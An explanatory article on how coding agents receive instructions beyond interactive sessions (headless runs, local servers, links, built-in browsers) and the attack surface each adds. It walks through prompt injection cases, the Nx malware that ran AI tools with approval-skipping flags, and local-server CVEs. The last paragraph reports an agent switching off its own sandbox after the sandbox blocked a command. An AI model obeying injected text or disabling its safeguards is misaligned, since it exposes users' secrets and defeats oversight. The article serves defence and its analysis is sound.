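# Ways to drive a coding agent beyond the interactive session, and the attack surface they add

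## What is an instruction channel, and why does each one matter?

A coding agent is a program that does software work for a person. A large language model reads the code and outputs actions to take, such as editing a file or running the tests, and the software around the model carries them out. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) describe three generations of coding tools: tools that completed code as a developer typed, from 2020; assistants that answered in a chat window, from 2022; and agents with access to files, a shell and the web, since 2024. The last step matters most for security because the model's output now takes effect without a person first copying it out of a chat window.

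An instruction channel is any path by which text or a control message reaches a coding agent and can change what it does. A developer typing in a terminal or an editor uses one, but the same agent can also take input from a script, a phone, a chat app, a timer, an event in a code repository or a file in the project folder. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the underlying loop as identical whether a person uses the terminal, the desktop app, Slack or a build pipeline, and Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle for programs that start the agent from code. Adding a channel to an agent on a laptop therefore leaves its abilities roughly unchanged but lets more people and programs use them.

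### One turn of an agent

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text the model reads, runs the tool calls the model proposes, and enforces permissions. A tool call is a structured request, such as one to run a shell command in a particular folder. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, describes one turn of Codex in enough detail to follow the text at each step.

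Codex builds the model's prompt from many items, most of which have one of four roles. In descending order of priority, these are system, developer, user and assistant. The developer's request comes last, after the definitions of the available tools, a message about what the sandbox permits, any standing instructions from the developer's configuration, further instructions that Codex gathers from several places including the project, and a note of the current folder and shell.

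The model then returns either a final message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times within a single turn, until the model returns a message for the user and no tool call.

The output of a command therefore becomes part of the same prompt as the developer's request. It stays there because Codex sends the full history with every query, until the history grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A sentence the agent read in a log file at its third step is normally still in the prompt at its thirtieth.

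A command the model proposes must pass a permission check before it runs. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order of checks in Claude Code's auto mode, which has a number of exceptions. The user's own allow, ask or deny rules apply first. Most read-only actions and edits inside the working folder then pass. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that reviews the action before it runs. If the classifier blocks the call, the first model receives the reason as text and continues from there. In Manual mode, a person reviews the call instead of the classifier. The harness stops and shows an approval prompt asking whether to run that call.

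### What an instructed agent can reach

Anthropic describes Claude Code's terminal access as "any command you could run", including build tools, git, package managers and scripts. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) divides what an agent does into reading, writing and executing, and treats executing as by far the broadest. An unrestricted shell command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a repository's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges.

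On a working developer's laptop, the agent can reach the source code of every project on the disk, the environment variables of the shell that started it, password files with names like `.env`, SSH keys for logging in to servers, cloud logins, and whatever token git uses to push to GitHub. The actions that Claude Code's classifier blocks by default also show what is within reach. They include putting SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser profiles or shell history into a commit, requesting credentials from a cloud machine's metadata service, deploying to production, and deleting cloud storage in bulk.

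The working folder is a weaker boundary than it looks. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools go outside the folder where it started. Anthropic notes that this boundary is only a permission prompt, and a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Confining a command requires a sandbox, a limit that the operating system enforces on a running process. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. By default, local Codex commands have no network access and can write only in the active workspace.

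Bolin states that the sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own guardrails. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting an agent to outside programs. Maloyan and Namiot list three things an MCP server can offer: resources, which are data to read; prompts, which are reusable instruction templates; and tools, which are functions the agent can call. A server for an issue tracker might let the agent read tickets and change them, so one connection adds both authority and a new source of text. Anthropic checks the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

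### Tasks, control messages and data

A channel may carry three things. It helps to distinguish them, although the harness and the model do not always do so.

A task is what the user wants done, such as "fix the failing tests". A control message changes how the harness runs the agent, for example by approving a call, stopping the agent, changing the model or switching to a looser permission mode. In a Claude Code terminal, Esc cancels the running tool call and Shift+Tab cycles through the permission modes. Data is everything the agent reads while working, including source files, web pages, tickets and test output. A sender who can only supply data should have no control over the agent, but one who can answer approval prompts has much of the user's power.

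In practice the categories overlap, because an ordinary chat message can also carry an approval. When the classifier in auto mode has blocked an action, it can treat a message from the user as approval and lift the block if the message is specific enough. To approve a force push, for example, the user has to mention both the push and the branch it would overwrite. Anthropic doesn't let any message lift some blocks. Chat can also carry a prohibition, though less reliably. "Don't push" holds until the user lifts it, but Claude Code stores it only in the conversation, where it can be lost when the harness condenses a long history. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

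The leak that causes most of the trouble runs from data to task.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, Anthropic's *Secure deployment* describes a repository whose README contains unusual instructions, which the agent incorporates into its actions in ways the operator did not expect. Bouras and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a contributor plants a test fixture that prints an official-looking notice among the test results. The notice says that a signing key has changed and that a source file needs the new value, which is actually the attacker's. A rule against suspicious commands would not catch this, because the edit changes an ordinary source file and opens no network connection.

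A model can follow instructions planted in data because the request, the README and the test output all reach it as one sequence of tokens. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a person could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. AT&T stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which a language model doesn't have. Schneier puts buffer overflows and SQL injection (in which database input turns into database commands) in the same family.

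The roles in Codex's prompt are an attempt to make up for that. They indicate how much weight the model should give each item, but they are still labels on text that a single model reads. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* makes the general point that detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking which text is data all add a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that does not inherently have one.

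Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide which label each input gets. In a session that a developer starts, Bouras and colleagues trust three things: the request, the system prompt that the developer configured, and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the repository or from command output as untrusted, and they name five entry points: the README, the AGENTS.md file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically, skill files (prompt templates kept in the project), comments in source code, and tool output. Codex, however, gives project instructions the user role, the same role as the developer's request, which is sensible for a team's coding conventions but riskier when a stranger wrote the repository.

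Training newer models to resist injection reduces the problem, but this defence still relies on a probabilistic guess about whether some text is an instruction, and the guess is sometimes wrong. In Bouras and colleagues' trials, the injected action ran in 33 to 47 of 75 attempts under each of three conventional permission schemes. They and the NCSC both prefer to think of the agent as a confused deputy, an older security term for a program with real authority that an outsider tricks into using that authority on the outsider's behalf. The harness holds the user's privileges, and the model chooses which files and commands to use them on. On that view, the useful defences are outside the model and limit who can put text in front of it and what its tool calls can do afterwards.

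### Five questions for any channel

The same five questions bring out the difference between one channel and another.

1. Who can send something through it, including people who can only supply data?
2. What gate (a login, a token, a list of permitted senders) decides whether a message gets in?
3. Where does the agent run?
4. What authority does it have there: files, commands, network access, credentials?
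5. Does a person approve its actions before they happen?

The interactive session is the baseline. Its direct sender is whoever sits at the keyboard, and the gate is the login to the machine. Its indirect senders are anyone who wrote something the agent reads, and they face almost no gate.

Workspace trust covers part of that gap by asking the developer once whether a project folder may use its own settings and code in the agent. Claude Code asks this the first time a developer starts an interactive session in the folder, and it normally asks separately about any MCP servers the project defines. Codex may start in read-only mode until the developer trusts the folder. Even in a trusted folder, Claude Code ignores a project settings file that sets sessions to start in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses permissions, the two modes that remove routine prompts.

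The agent runs on the developer's machine with the permissions of the developer's account, except any that a sandbox or deny rule removes. By contrast, each cloud session that Anthropic hosts gets its own virtual machine, and the developer's GitHub credential stays outside that machine, behind a proxy.

The 2025 description of coding agents as asking before they act may be out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the switch to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the default starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Claude Code goes back to asking a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. When Claude Code sends the request for review, it leaves out tool results, so text from a hostile web page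 can't reach the classifier directly, but the classifier does read the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file. Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, though OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option to send them to a reviewer agent.

Claude Code also has modes that are stricter or more permissive than these. Accept edits mode allows file changes in the working folder but prompts the user before most other commands. In plan mode, the agent explores without editing source files. The `dontAsk` mode denies every call that would otherwise prompt the user, which suits an unattended run with a fixed list of permitted tools. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips nearly all checks.

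It is unclear how much safety is lost by removing the person from the approval step. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of manual prompts, which suggests that human approval was never as strong a check as it sounds. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most proposed commands are presumably fine, and it does not measure the more important number, how many bad commands people catch. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

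The interactive session still has the advantage that the person who set the task is usually watching and can press Esc. Most other channels provide less of this oversight. The examples below come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*.

| Channel family | Examples in Claude Code | Who or what can send | Where the agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive session | Terminal, desktop app, editor extension | The developer | Usually the developer's machine |
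| Scripts and programs | Headless runs, Agent SDK | Any program able to start the agent | Wherever the script runs |
| Other software on the same machine | Links that open a session, messages between sessions | The author of a link that someone clicks, another agent | The developer's machine |
| Phone or browser | Remote Control | The developer, from another device | The developer's machine |
| Chat messages and webhooks | Channels that push events into a session | Chat users, alerting systems, other services | Wherever the session is open |
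| Schedules, API calls and repository events | Scheduled tasks | A timer, a program, a GitHub event | The cloud, or the developer's machine for some timers |
| Build pipelines | GitHub Actions, GitLab CI/CD | People who write in issues and pull requests | The build machine |
| Project files | CLAUDE.md, settings, skills, hooks | Anyone who can change the repository | Wherever someone opens the project |
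| Plugins and MCP servers | Plugins, mods, connectors | The author of the plugin or server, and of any data it supplies | Wherever the session runs |

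## How do scripts and programs run an agent with nobody present?

In a headless run, a command or program starts the agent without an interactive session. The caller passes in a task, the agent runs its usual loop, and the process prints an answer and exits. Developers use headless runs to check a diff before a commit, explain a failed build, or add comments to a hundred files in a row. Build servers use the same commands.

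### From the command to the exit

In Claude Code, the flag `-p` (short for `--print`) makes a run headless. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* gives the example `claude -p "Find and fix the bug in auth.py" --allowedTools "Read,Edit,Bash"`. The first quoted string is the prompt, and `--allowedTools` lists the tools that may run without approval.

Text can also arrive on standard input, the stream through which one command-line program passes its output to the next. If a script pipes a build log into `claude -p`, the model receives the log along with the prompt, up to 10 MB. The harness also loads whatever an interactive session would load from the working folder and the user's home folder: the CLAUDE.md file, plugins, MCP servers, and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at set points. The `--bare` flag turns off this loading. Anthropic recommends the flag for scripts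 and announced in May 2026 that a future release would make it the default for `-p`.

When the agent finishes, the process writes its final answer to standard output, as plain text unless the caller asks for JSON. The JSON version includes the cost of the run and a session identifier, and the caller can supply a schema that specifies the fields the answer must have. A later command can pass the identifier to `--resume` to continue the same conversation.

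The other products work in much the same way but treat piped text differently. In Codex the command is `codex exec`. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, Codex treats piped text as additional context if the caller also gives a prompt as an argument, and as the whole prompt if not. GitHub documents that `copilot -p` ignores piped text when there is a prompt argument. Cursor's command is `agent -p`. According to Cursor's *Output format*, the tool also infers headless mode without the flag when a script pipes text in or sends the output somewhere other than a terminal.

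### Agents inside other programs

A program that needs more control than a single command offers can use a software development kit (SDK). Anthropic describes its Agent SDK as Claude Code "as a library", and publishes it for Python and TypeScript. The calling program supplies the prompt, receives each message as an object, and can register a callback, a function of its own that decides whether a tool call may go ahead. Anthropic's *Overview*, from 2025, suggests uses such as an assistant for on-call engineers or a customer support agent. People who use such a tool may never see the coding agent inside it. According to the *Overview*, the SDK supports the same hooks, commands and CLAUDE.md files as Claude Code and reads them from the same places on disk.

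Some harnesses can also keep running and serve another program over standard input and output. With the Agent Client Protocol, that program is usually a code editor. The editor starts the agent as a child process, writes messages to its input, and reads replies and permission requests from its output, so the editor shows the approval prompt. A coding agent is usually an MCP client, but it can also run as an MCP server, which lets another application call its abilities as tools. A connection over standard input and output needs no network port and has no login of its own. The program that started the agent sends the messages and decides whether a person ever sees a permission request.

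### When a tool call needs approval

In a terminal session, a call that needs approval waits until somebody answers. A headless run can't wait for an answer, so the caller or the harness has to decide whether to allow the call.

The caller can approve tools in advance. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash` allows every command, while `Bash(git diff *)` allows any command that begins with `git diff`. Without the space before the asterisk, the second rule would also match `git diff-index`. Even a rule that allows only `npm test` can let an agent run nearly anything if the agent can also edit the project's files, because those files define what `npm test` runs.

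The caller can also hand the permission question to a program, through an SDK callback or, on the command line, through Claude Code's `--permission-prompt-tool` flag. The program might forward the question to a person, apply its own rule, or approve every request, which would leave the run without an effective check.

If the caller does neither, the products differ. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that headless and SDK runs start in Manual mode, even on plans where terminal sessions start in auto mode. How a run handles a blocked action depends on the mode and perhaps the version. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a run in accept edits mode aborts when the agent attempts a command that no rule allows. The `dontAsk` mode denies such calls instead. In September, Anthropic wrote that in auto mode, once the classifier has blocked enough actions that a terminal session would ask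 the user, a headless run without a prompt tool drops the action and the agent keeps working. Because a run can continue after an action is blocked, a script can't assume that every step ran just because the run finished.

Codex relies on its sandbox, which is read-only by default in `codex exec`, so the caller must choose a wider one to allow edits. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* (2025), an earlier version of the guide that survives in another project's repository, states that Codex never asks for approvals in this mode. Cursor applies the same approval rules as in an interactive session and rejects any action that would need a person's approval. Cursor's *Using Headless CLI* lists file edits inside the workspace among the actions that run without approval, while writes to protected places such as `.git/hooks/` fail.

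Copilot runs searches and read-only commands automatically, and GitHub tells callers to add an approval option to let it modify or execute files. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about how broad that option must be. In April 2026, its command reference listed `--allow-all-tools` as "required" for programmatic use, but GitHub's June examples include one run with no approval flag and others that allow only `git` or `npm` commands. Someone who follows the command reference will grant far more access than a script needs.

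| Product | Runs without extra flags | What happens to the rest | Flag that removes most checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reads | Denied, or the run aborts | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Codex | Commands that need neither file writes nor network access | The sandbox blocks it | `--sandbox danger-full-access` |
| Copilot CLI | Reads, searches, read-only shell commands | Needs an approval option | `--allow-all` or `--yolo` |
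| Cursor | Reads, workspace edits, allowlisted or sandboxed commands | Rejected | `--force` or `--yolo` |

With these defaults, "fix the bug" produces an edited file in Cursor and, at most, a suggested fix in Codex.

The flags in the last column don't remove every limit. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a deny rule overrides `--allow-all`, and deny rules also override the equivalent flags in Claude Code and Cursor. Claude Code also refuses to delete certain critical folders in a headless run, whatever the flag. Still, Anthropic warns that its bypass mode "offers no protection against prompt injection" and reserves it for containers and virtual machines. The first time someone enables the mode in an interactive session, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility, but a `-p` run doesn't show this dialog.

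GitHub lists an environment variable for Copilot, `COPILOT_ALLOW_ALL`, that grants full permissions when set to `true`. If a developer sets it in a shell startup file, later Copilot runs from that shell get those permissions without any sign of this in the scripts.

### Who can start a headless run

None of these commands requires the calling program to identify itself. `codex exec` reuses the developer's saved login. Claude Code can read its login from the operating system's keychain, except in bare mode, which requires the caller to supply an API key. Copilot checks three environment variables for a token, and other GitHub tools commonly use two of them, `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

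Any process running under the developer's operating-system account can therefore start the installed agent and use its stored login. That includes build scripts, editor extensions and the installers of third-party packages. Bare mode doesn't change this, since the caller decides whether to use it.

An off switch inside the product has the same weakness. Cursor lets a team administrator disable headless mode, but calls this "a usage policy, not a security boundary". The check runs on the team member's machine, where a modified client can skip it, and the run goes ahead if the tool can't load the team's settings. The setting also doesn't cover the Cursor SDK. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier by default blocks an agent that tries to launch another agent without approvals or a sandbox, but it doesn't check an ordinary program that does the same.

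### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, malware in Nx, a JavaScript build system with about six million installs a week, used this route. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, describes how attackers exploited a flaw in the project's GitHub automation, stole the token it used to publish on the npm package registry, and released malicious versions on August 26. Strumpflohner says these were live for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity, says just over five.

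The malicious packages ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. The script collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It also checked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool headlessly with its flag for skipping approvals and prompted it to search the disk for interesting files and list their paths. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository on the victim's GitHub account.

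Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts over 1,700 users whose secrets leaked publicly in this first phase. GitGuardian (2025) examined the repositories that appeared during the first day and found 2,349 distinct secrets from 1,079 systems. Wiz reports that roughly half of the victims had an AI tool installed, while GitGuardian reports a third. The figures may differ because the companies worked from different samples.

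GitGuardian and Wiz agree more closely on how often the agents succeeded. GitGuardian found that the file list existed on only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried an AI tool, or 26%. Wiz found that the AI step succeeded in stealing data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian suggests that the models' refusals may have acted as an unintended security control. Given Wiz's breakdown, I think that explanation gets more prominence than it deserves.

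Refusals ended almost a quarter of the Claude interactions and a smaller share of the Gemini ones. Many other attempts failed for mundane reasons, such as an account without credit, a broken configuration, or a search limited to Nx's own folder. Gemini's default restriction to the workspace stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In some Claude cases, the user still had to accept the flag for skipping approvals. The current documentation no longer describes this requirement for `-p` runs.

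The agents added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets in the roughly 20,000 files leaked through the AI step, compared with more than 2,000 secrets in the whole leak. In the second phase, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens rather than the agents to make victims' private repositories public, over 6,700 of them by Wiz's count and 10,767 by GitGuardian's.

This is roughly what one would expect, because the malware already ran as the user and could open the same files itself. Using an agent let it describe a search in plain language instead of code, which Wiz thinks could help malware evade detection, but it also made the search less reliable. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* places this in the older tradition of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on the machine. The success rates come from the models and harnesses of August 2025,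 and a more capable agent might search better or refuse more often. Either way, an installed agent offers much more to someone who can't already run code on the machine than to someone who can, for whom it is a convenience.

### A log file that strangers can write to

Suppose a developer runs this script every morning on the server that hosts a web application:

```bash
tail -n 200 app.log | claude -p "Identify the likely root cause of these errors" > triage.md
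```

OpenAI gives nearly the same example for Codex. If only the developer's code determines what goes into the log, the script is fairly harmless. But web applications often log the URLs visitors request and the user names they enter in failed logins, and a visitor can write instructions to the agent in either.

| Question | Only trusted code writes the log | Strangers can add text to the log |
|---|---|---|
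| Who can send? | The developer | The developer, and anyone who can reach the website |
| What is the gate? | The account on the server | For log text, whatever the application agrees to record |
| Where does the agent run? | The server | The server |
| What authority does it have? | Whatever the flags and the account allow | The same, but a stranger's text may now direct it |
| Does a person approve its actions? | No | No |

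The command is identical in both columns. With `--allowedTools "Bash"` added, a successful injection would let a stranger run shell commands on the server. Without that flag, the agent can still read files in the working folder, which may include a `.env` file of passwords, and copy their contents into its answer. Here the answer goes to a local file. One of OpenAI's other examples posts Codex's summary of a build log as a comment on a pull request, and in a public repository anyone could read a password leaked this way.

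An injection can also do damage without any tool call. GitHub shows a script that asks Copilot whether a project has errors, then branches on a yes or no. If injected text changes the answer, it also changes which branch the script takes. A JSON schema wouldn't prevent this, because it constrains the answer's format but doesn't check whether the answer is true. The injected text also stays in the history when a session is resumed, so a first run that only reads the log could pass it to a second run that has permission to edit code.

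How the script passes in the log also matters. Codex at least labels piped text as context when there is a separate prompt, although the model still reads both as one sequence. If the script pastes the log into the prompt, the stranger's words become part of the developer's request. With Copilot, the model never sees a log piped alongside `-p`, and if the developer fixes that by dropping `-p`, the log becomes the prompt.

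Summarizing a log this way needs no tools, because the text is already in the prompt. The safest version of the script therefore denies the agent file, shell and network tools, uses `--bare` to leave out the project's hooks and MCP servers, and sends the result to a person to read. A stranger could still make the summary wrong, but couldn't make the agent call a tool.

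## How can other software and web pages on the same machine reach an agent?

An editor that starts an agent as a child process can communicate with it over a private channel, but this works only for one program and one agent. A developer may start Claude Code in a terminal and want it to know which lines they have selected in an editor that was already running. A desktop app and an editor extension may both need to show the same session. In these cases, one of the programs opens a local listener, which means it reserves a numbered port or a named endpoint in the operating system and accepts connections from other programs.

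Either the agent or a helper program listens for connections. Claude Code's editor extension runs the listener, and the agent connects to it. Codex has an app server, which OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes as a long-lived process that hosts the agent's conversations. It runs a separate core session for each conversation. Programs that receive webhooks for a running session may also listen locally.

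### Why 127.0.0.1 is not a login

A local listener usually has the address 127.0.0.1, also called loopback, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Traffic to that address never leaves the machine, so other computers can't connect to it. But the address doesn't identify which program is connecting, and any process on the machine can normally connect to a loopback port, including one run by a different user account.

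On a shared server, an open listener is a greater risk than an installed agent, because a user who connects to a colleague's unprotected listener may get an agent with the colleague's files and login. Running the `claude` command gives that user an agent with only their own files and login.

Operating systems also offer local connections that don't use a port, such as Unix sockets and Windows named pipes. They have access permissions, as files do, but these only protect the connection if they are set correctly. *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension* (Hand, 2026) describes a pipe on a Windows workstation that was open to the Everyone group. Its name suggested a bridge between Claude and the browser, and Hand found no documentation for its protocol. Web pages can't open named pipes, so only local software could use this route.

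As the Nx malware showed, software that already runs with the developer's permissions gains little from going through an agent. The web browser is a more serious exposure because it is also a local process and constantly runs code written by strangers.

### How a web page gets through

Connections opened by a web page's script come from the developer's own machine, so a server on 127.0.0.1 can't distinguish them from other local connections by address.

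Browsers restrict a web page's connections to a local server by comparing their origins. An origin consists of a scheme, host and port, so a page at `https://example.com` and a server at `http://127.0.0.1:4096` have different origins. A script usually can't read a response from another origin, but it can still send some requests. If a request resembles one that a plain web form could make, the browser sends it but doesn't let the script read the response. By then, the server may already have acted on the request.

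Before sending most other requests, such as those labelled as JSON, the browser checks whether the server accepts them from the page's site. The server responds with CORS (cross-origin resource sharing) headers. If those headers allow every site, any page can send the server JSON commands and read the results.

WebSockets follow a different rule. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time, and the browser doesn't apply the restriction on reading responses to it. The server has to do the checking:

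1. The page's script asks the browser to open a WebSocket to a port on 127.0.0.1.
2. The browser sends an opening request and adds an `Origin` header that names the page's site. The script can't change or remove this header.
3. The server compares the header with the origins it accepts, and refuses the connection if there is no match.

If the server doesn't check the `Origin` header, the page can exchange messages with it freely. The check only works against browsers, because any other local program can set the header to any value or omit it.

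DNS translates names such as `example.com` into numeric addresses. DNS rebinding gets around the comparison of origins by changing the address that a name refers to.

1. The developer opens a page at `attacker.example`. The attacker serves it on the same port number that the local server uses, and sets the DNS answer to expire quickly.
2. The attacker changes the DNS record for `attacker.example` to 127.0.0.1.
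3. The page's script requests something more from `attacker.example`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the developer's own machine.
4. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser treats the local server's response as coming from the page's own site and lets the script read it.

Checking `Origin` alone can miss DNS rebinding, because browsers normally omit that header from GET requests to the page's own origin. The server can instead check the `Host` header, which still contains the attacker's domain, such as `attacker.example`.

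The server can also require a token, a random secret that the legitimate client reads from somewhere a web page can't. A token protects against all of these routes and, if only the developer's account can read it, against other users of the machine. It doesn't keep out a process running as the developer, which can usually read it too. Some browsers now ask the user before letting a public site contact the local machine, but the server can't control which browser the developer uses.

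### Three servers that let strangers in

Three published flaws show what happens when these checks are missing or the token leaks. The version ranges below come from GitLab's *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), GCVE's record (2026) and *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* from NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

| Product and flaw | Affected versions | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code editor extensions, CVE-2025-52882 | 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 for VS Code and its forks; 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 for JetBrains editors | No check on the origin of WebSocket connections | In VS Code, a web page could read arbitrary files |
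| OpenCode, CVE-2026-22812 | Before 1.0.216 | No login, and CORS headers that admitted any site | A web page or local process could run shell commands |
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | Before 2026.1.29 | The control page sent its token to an address taken from a link | An attacker could reconfigure the agent and run commands |

The Claude Code flaw is the clearest case of a missing origin check. If someone visited a malicious page while a vulnerable extension was running, the page could read files without sending the agent a prompt, because the weakness was in the extension. OpenCVE's *Claude Code IDE extensions allow websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. OpenCVE tells JetBrains users to update or uninstall any version of the plugin before 0.1.9 and then restart the editor.

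OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a more dangerous server. It started automatically, so a developer might not have known it was running. According to Strobes' *CVE-2026-22812*, it used port 4096 or higher by default, so an attacker could guess where a malicious page should try to connect. Once connected, the page could run shell commands with the user's privileges. This didn't require manipulating the model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

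Whoever found the OpenCode flaw emailed the project on November 17, 2025 and received no response. Strobes says exploits are available but reports a very low predicted probability that the flaw would be exploited in the following 30 days.

OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent rather than a coding agent, was vulnerable even though it used an authentication token. A gateway process runs on the user's machine, and the user manages it through a control page in the browser. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the control page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected as soon as it loaded, and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore collect the token by getting the user to open a link that gave the attacker's server as the gateway.

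With the token, the attacker could send control messages to the real gateway. According to GitLab, they could change the sandbox and tool policies, then perform privileged actions. The attacker could therefore remove the agent's limits before giving it any work. Restricting the gateway to loopback didn't help, because the victim's own browser made the connection. By February 3, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had rated the technical impact as total and recorded a proof-of-concept exploit.

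### How Codex and Antigravity guard their servers

The Codex app server has a safer default than OpenCode had. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists standard input and output as the default transport, which opens no port. A developer can instead choose a Unix socket, or a WebSocket on a specified address and port. OpenAI labels the WebSocket option experimental and unsupported.

In WebSocket mode, the server rejects any request that has an `Origin` header. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) dates this change to March 18. The rule is stricter than a list of permitted sites, and it suits a server that no web page needs to connect to. It also blocks DNS rebinding over a WebSocket, because the browser adds the header to every WebSocket request, even one to the page's own site.

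The rule doesn't restrict other local programs. For those, Codex relies on a token that the developer has to turn on. OpenAI's example of a local listener, `codex app-server --listen ws://127.0.0.1:4500`, doesn't set one. If a token is configured, the server checks it as the connection opens, before accepting any commands. Otherwise, the client must still send a name first, but it can choose that name. OpenAI also warns that non-loopback listeners currently accept unauthenticated connections by default.

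A client of the app server can start a conversation with approvals turned off, add text to a turn in progress, or, without starting a turn, insert items into the history the model sees. It can also read, write and delete files anywhere the account allows, and edit the user's configuration file. The `thread/shellCommand` command runs a shell command with full access, outside any sandbox set for the conversation.

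OpenAI intends these commands for programs such as its own VS Code extension, which need them to offer a full interface. Some experimental commands work only if the client opts in, but any client can do so, so this doesn't restrict access. Anyone who opens the WebSocket without requiring a token is therefore trusting every local program not to misuse the commands.

Google's AI code editor, Antigravity, uses a local language server to handle tasks from the editor and other sources, according to sudi's *RCE in Google Antigravity*, written a few weeks after the editor's release. The server uses a different random port for each run and checks every request for a header containing a random token. Earlier findings about DNS rebinding prompted this protection. A web page that rebinds its domain name to 127.0.0.1 can reach the port but doesn't have the token.

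The random port adds less protection, because a script can try many ports. Antigravity's editor also exposed the token by passing it to the server as a command-line argument, where sudi could see it in an ordinary process viewer. A web page can't read another program's arguments, but other software on the machine often can. Apparently for that reason, OpenAI prefers that Codex users keep the token in a file rather than put the raw token on the command line.

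### Links that open an agent

A web page can also reach an agent that has no listener. A program can register its own kind of link with the operating system, much as mail programs register `mailto:`. When someone clicks such a link, the browser passes the address to the program, which may read a folder and a prompt from it. Claude Code is one agent that can open a session from a link. A team might put one in an alert so that whoever is on call can start investigating with the prompt already typed.

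The risk depends mainly on what the program does with the prompt. If it only fills in the input box, the developer can read the text first, and the agent receives nothing until the developer presses Enter. If the program sends the prompt immediately, the click alone instructs the agent.

Browsers usually require the user's approval before opening another program, but that approval covers opening the program, not the text in the link. Workspace trust may require a second approval if the link opens an unfamiliar folder.

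Once the developer presses Enter, the agent treats the text as a request they typed themselves, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a hidden comment in a web page. A long prompt can hide one malicious line among twenty reasonable ones. If the developer misses that line and submits the prompt, only the session's usual permission mode can stop the agent from acting on it.

A link that contains a setting needs at least as much care as one that contains a prompt. The OpenClaw link contained only a server address, and the control page connected to that address without the user's confirmation. If the page had shown the new address and required confirmation before connecting, the user could have noticed the change.

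### Browsers inside coding assistants

Several coding assistants now have a built-in browser. The agent uses it to preview a web app, read documentation or click through an interface, as KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) explains. On October 29, 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, published a study of the browsers in five products. KIberblick regards the study as partly advertising for that reason, but considers the technical details well documented.

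Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. The vendors had loosened the restrictions in their built-in browsers so the assistant could preview local projects and read open tabs. Forever tested whether the rules still held, and in each product one of them failed.

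| Product | What got through | Did it instruct the agent? | Status on October 29 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page ran a program after one keypress | Yes | Patched October 1 | No reply to Forever |
| GitHub Copilot | A web page displayed a false address | No, but it gave the agent false data | Fixed in 1.1.29 on October 13 | Fixed before Forever filed a report |
| Codex | A local file read the rest of the disk | No | Open | No reply to a report of July 27 |
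| VS Code | A local file read the rest of the disk | No | Open | Declined, citing workspace trust |
| Claude Desktop | A local file read the rest of the disk | No | Not among the flaws reported as open | Declined Forever's report, citing workspace trust, but accepted another company's |

The report that Anthropic accepted came from Noma Security, one day after Forever filed its own on July 23.

Only the Cursor attack used prompt injection to make the agent issue a command. The page showed the developer a harmless-looking "Start setup" button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked for permission to run it, which the developer could give by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

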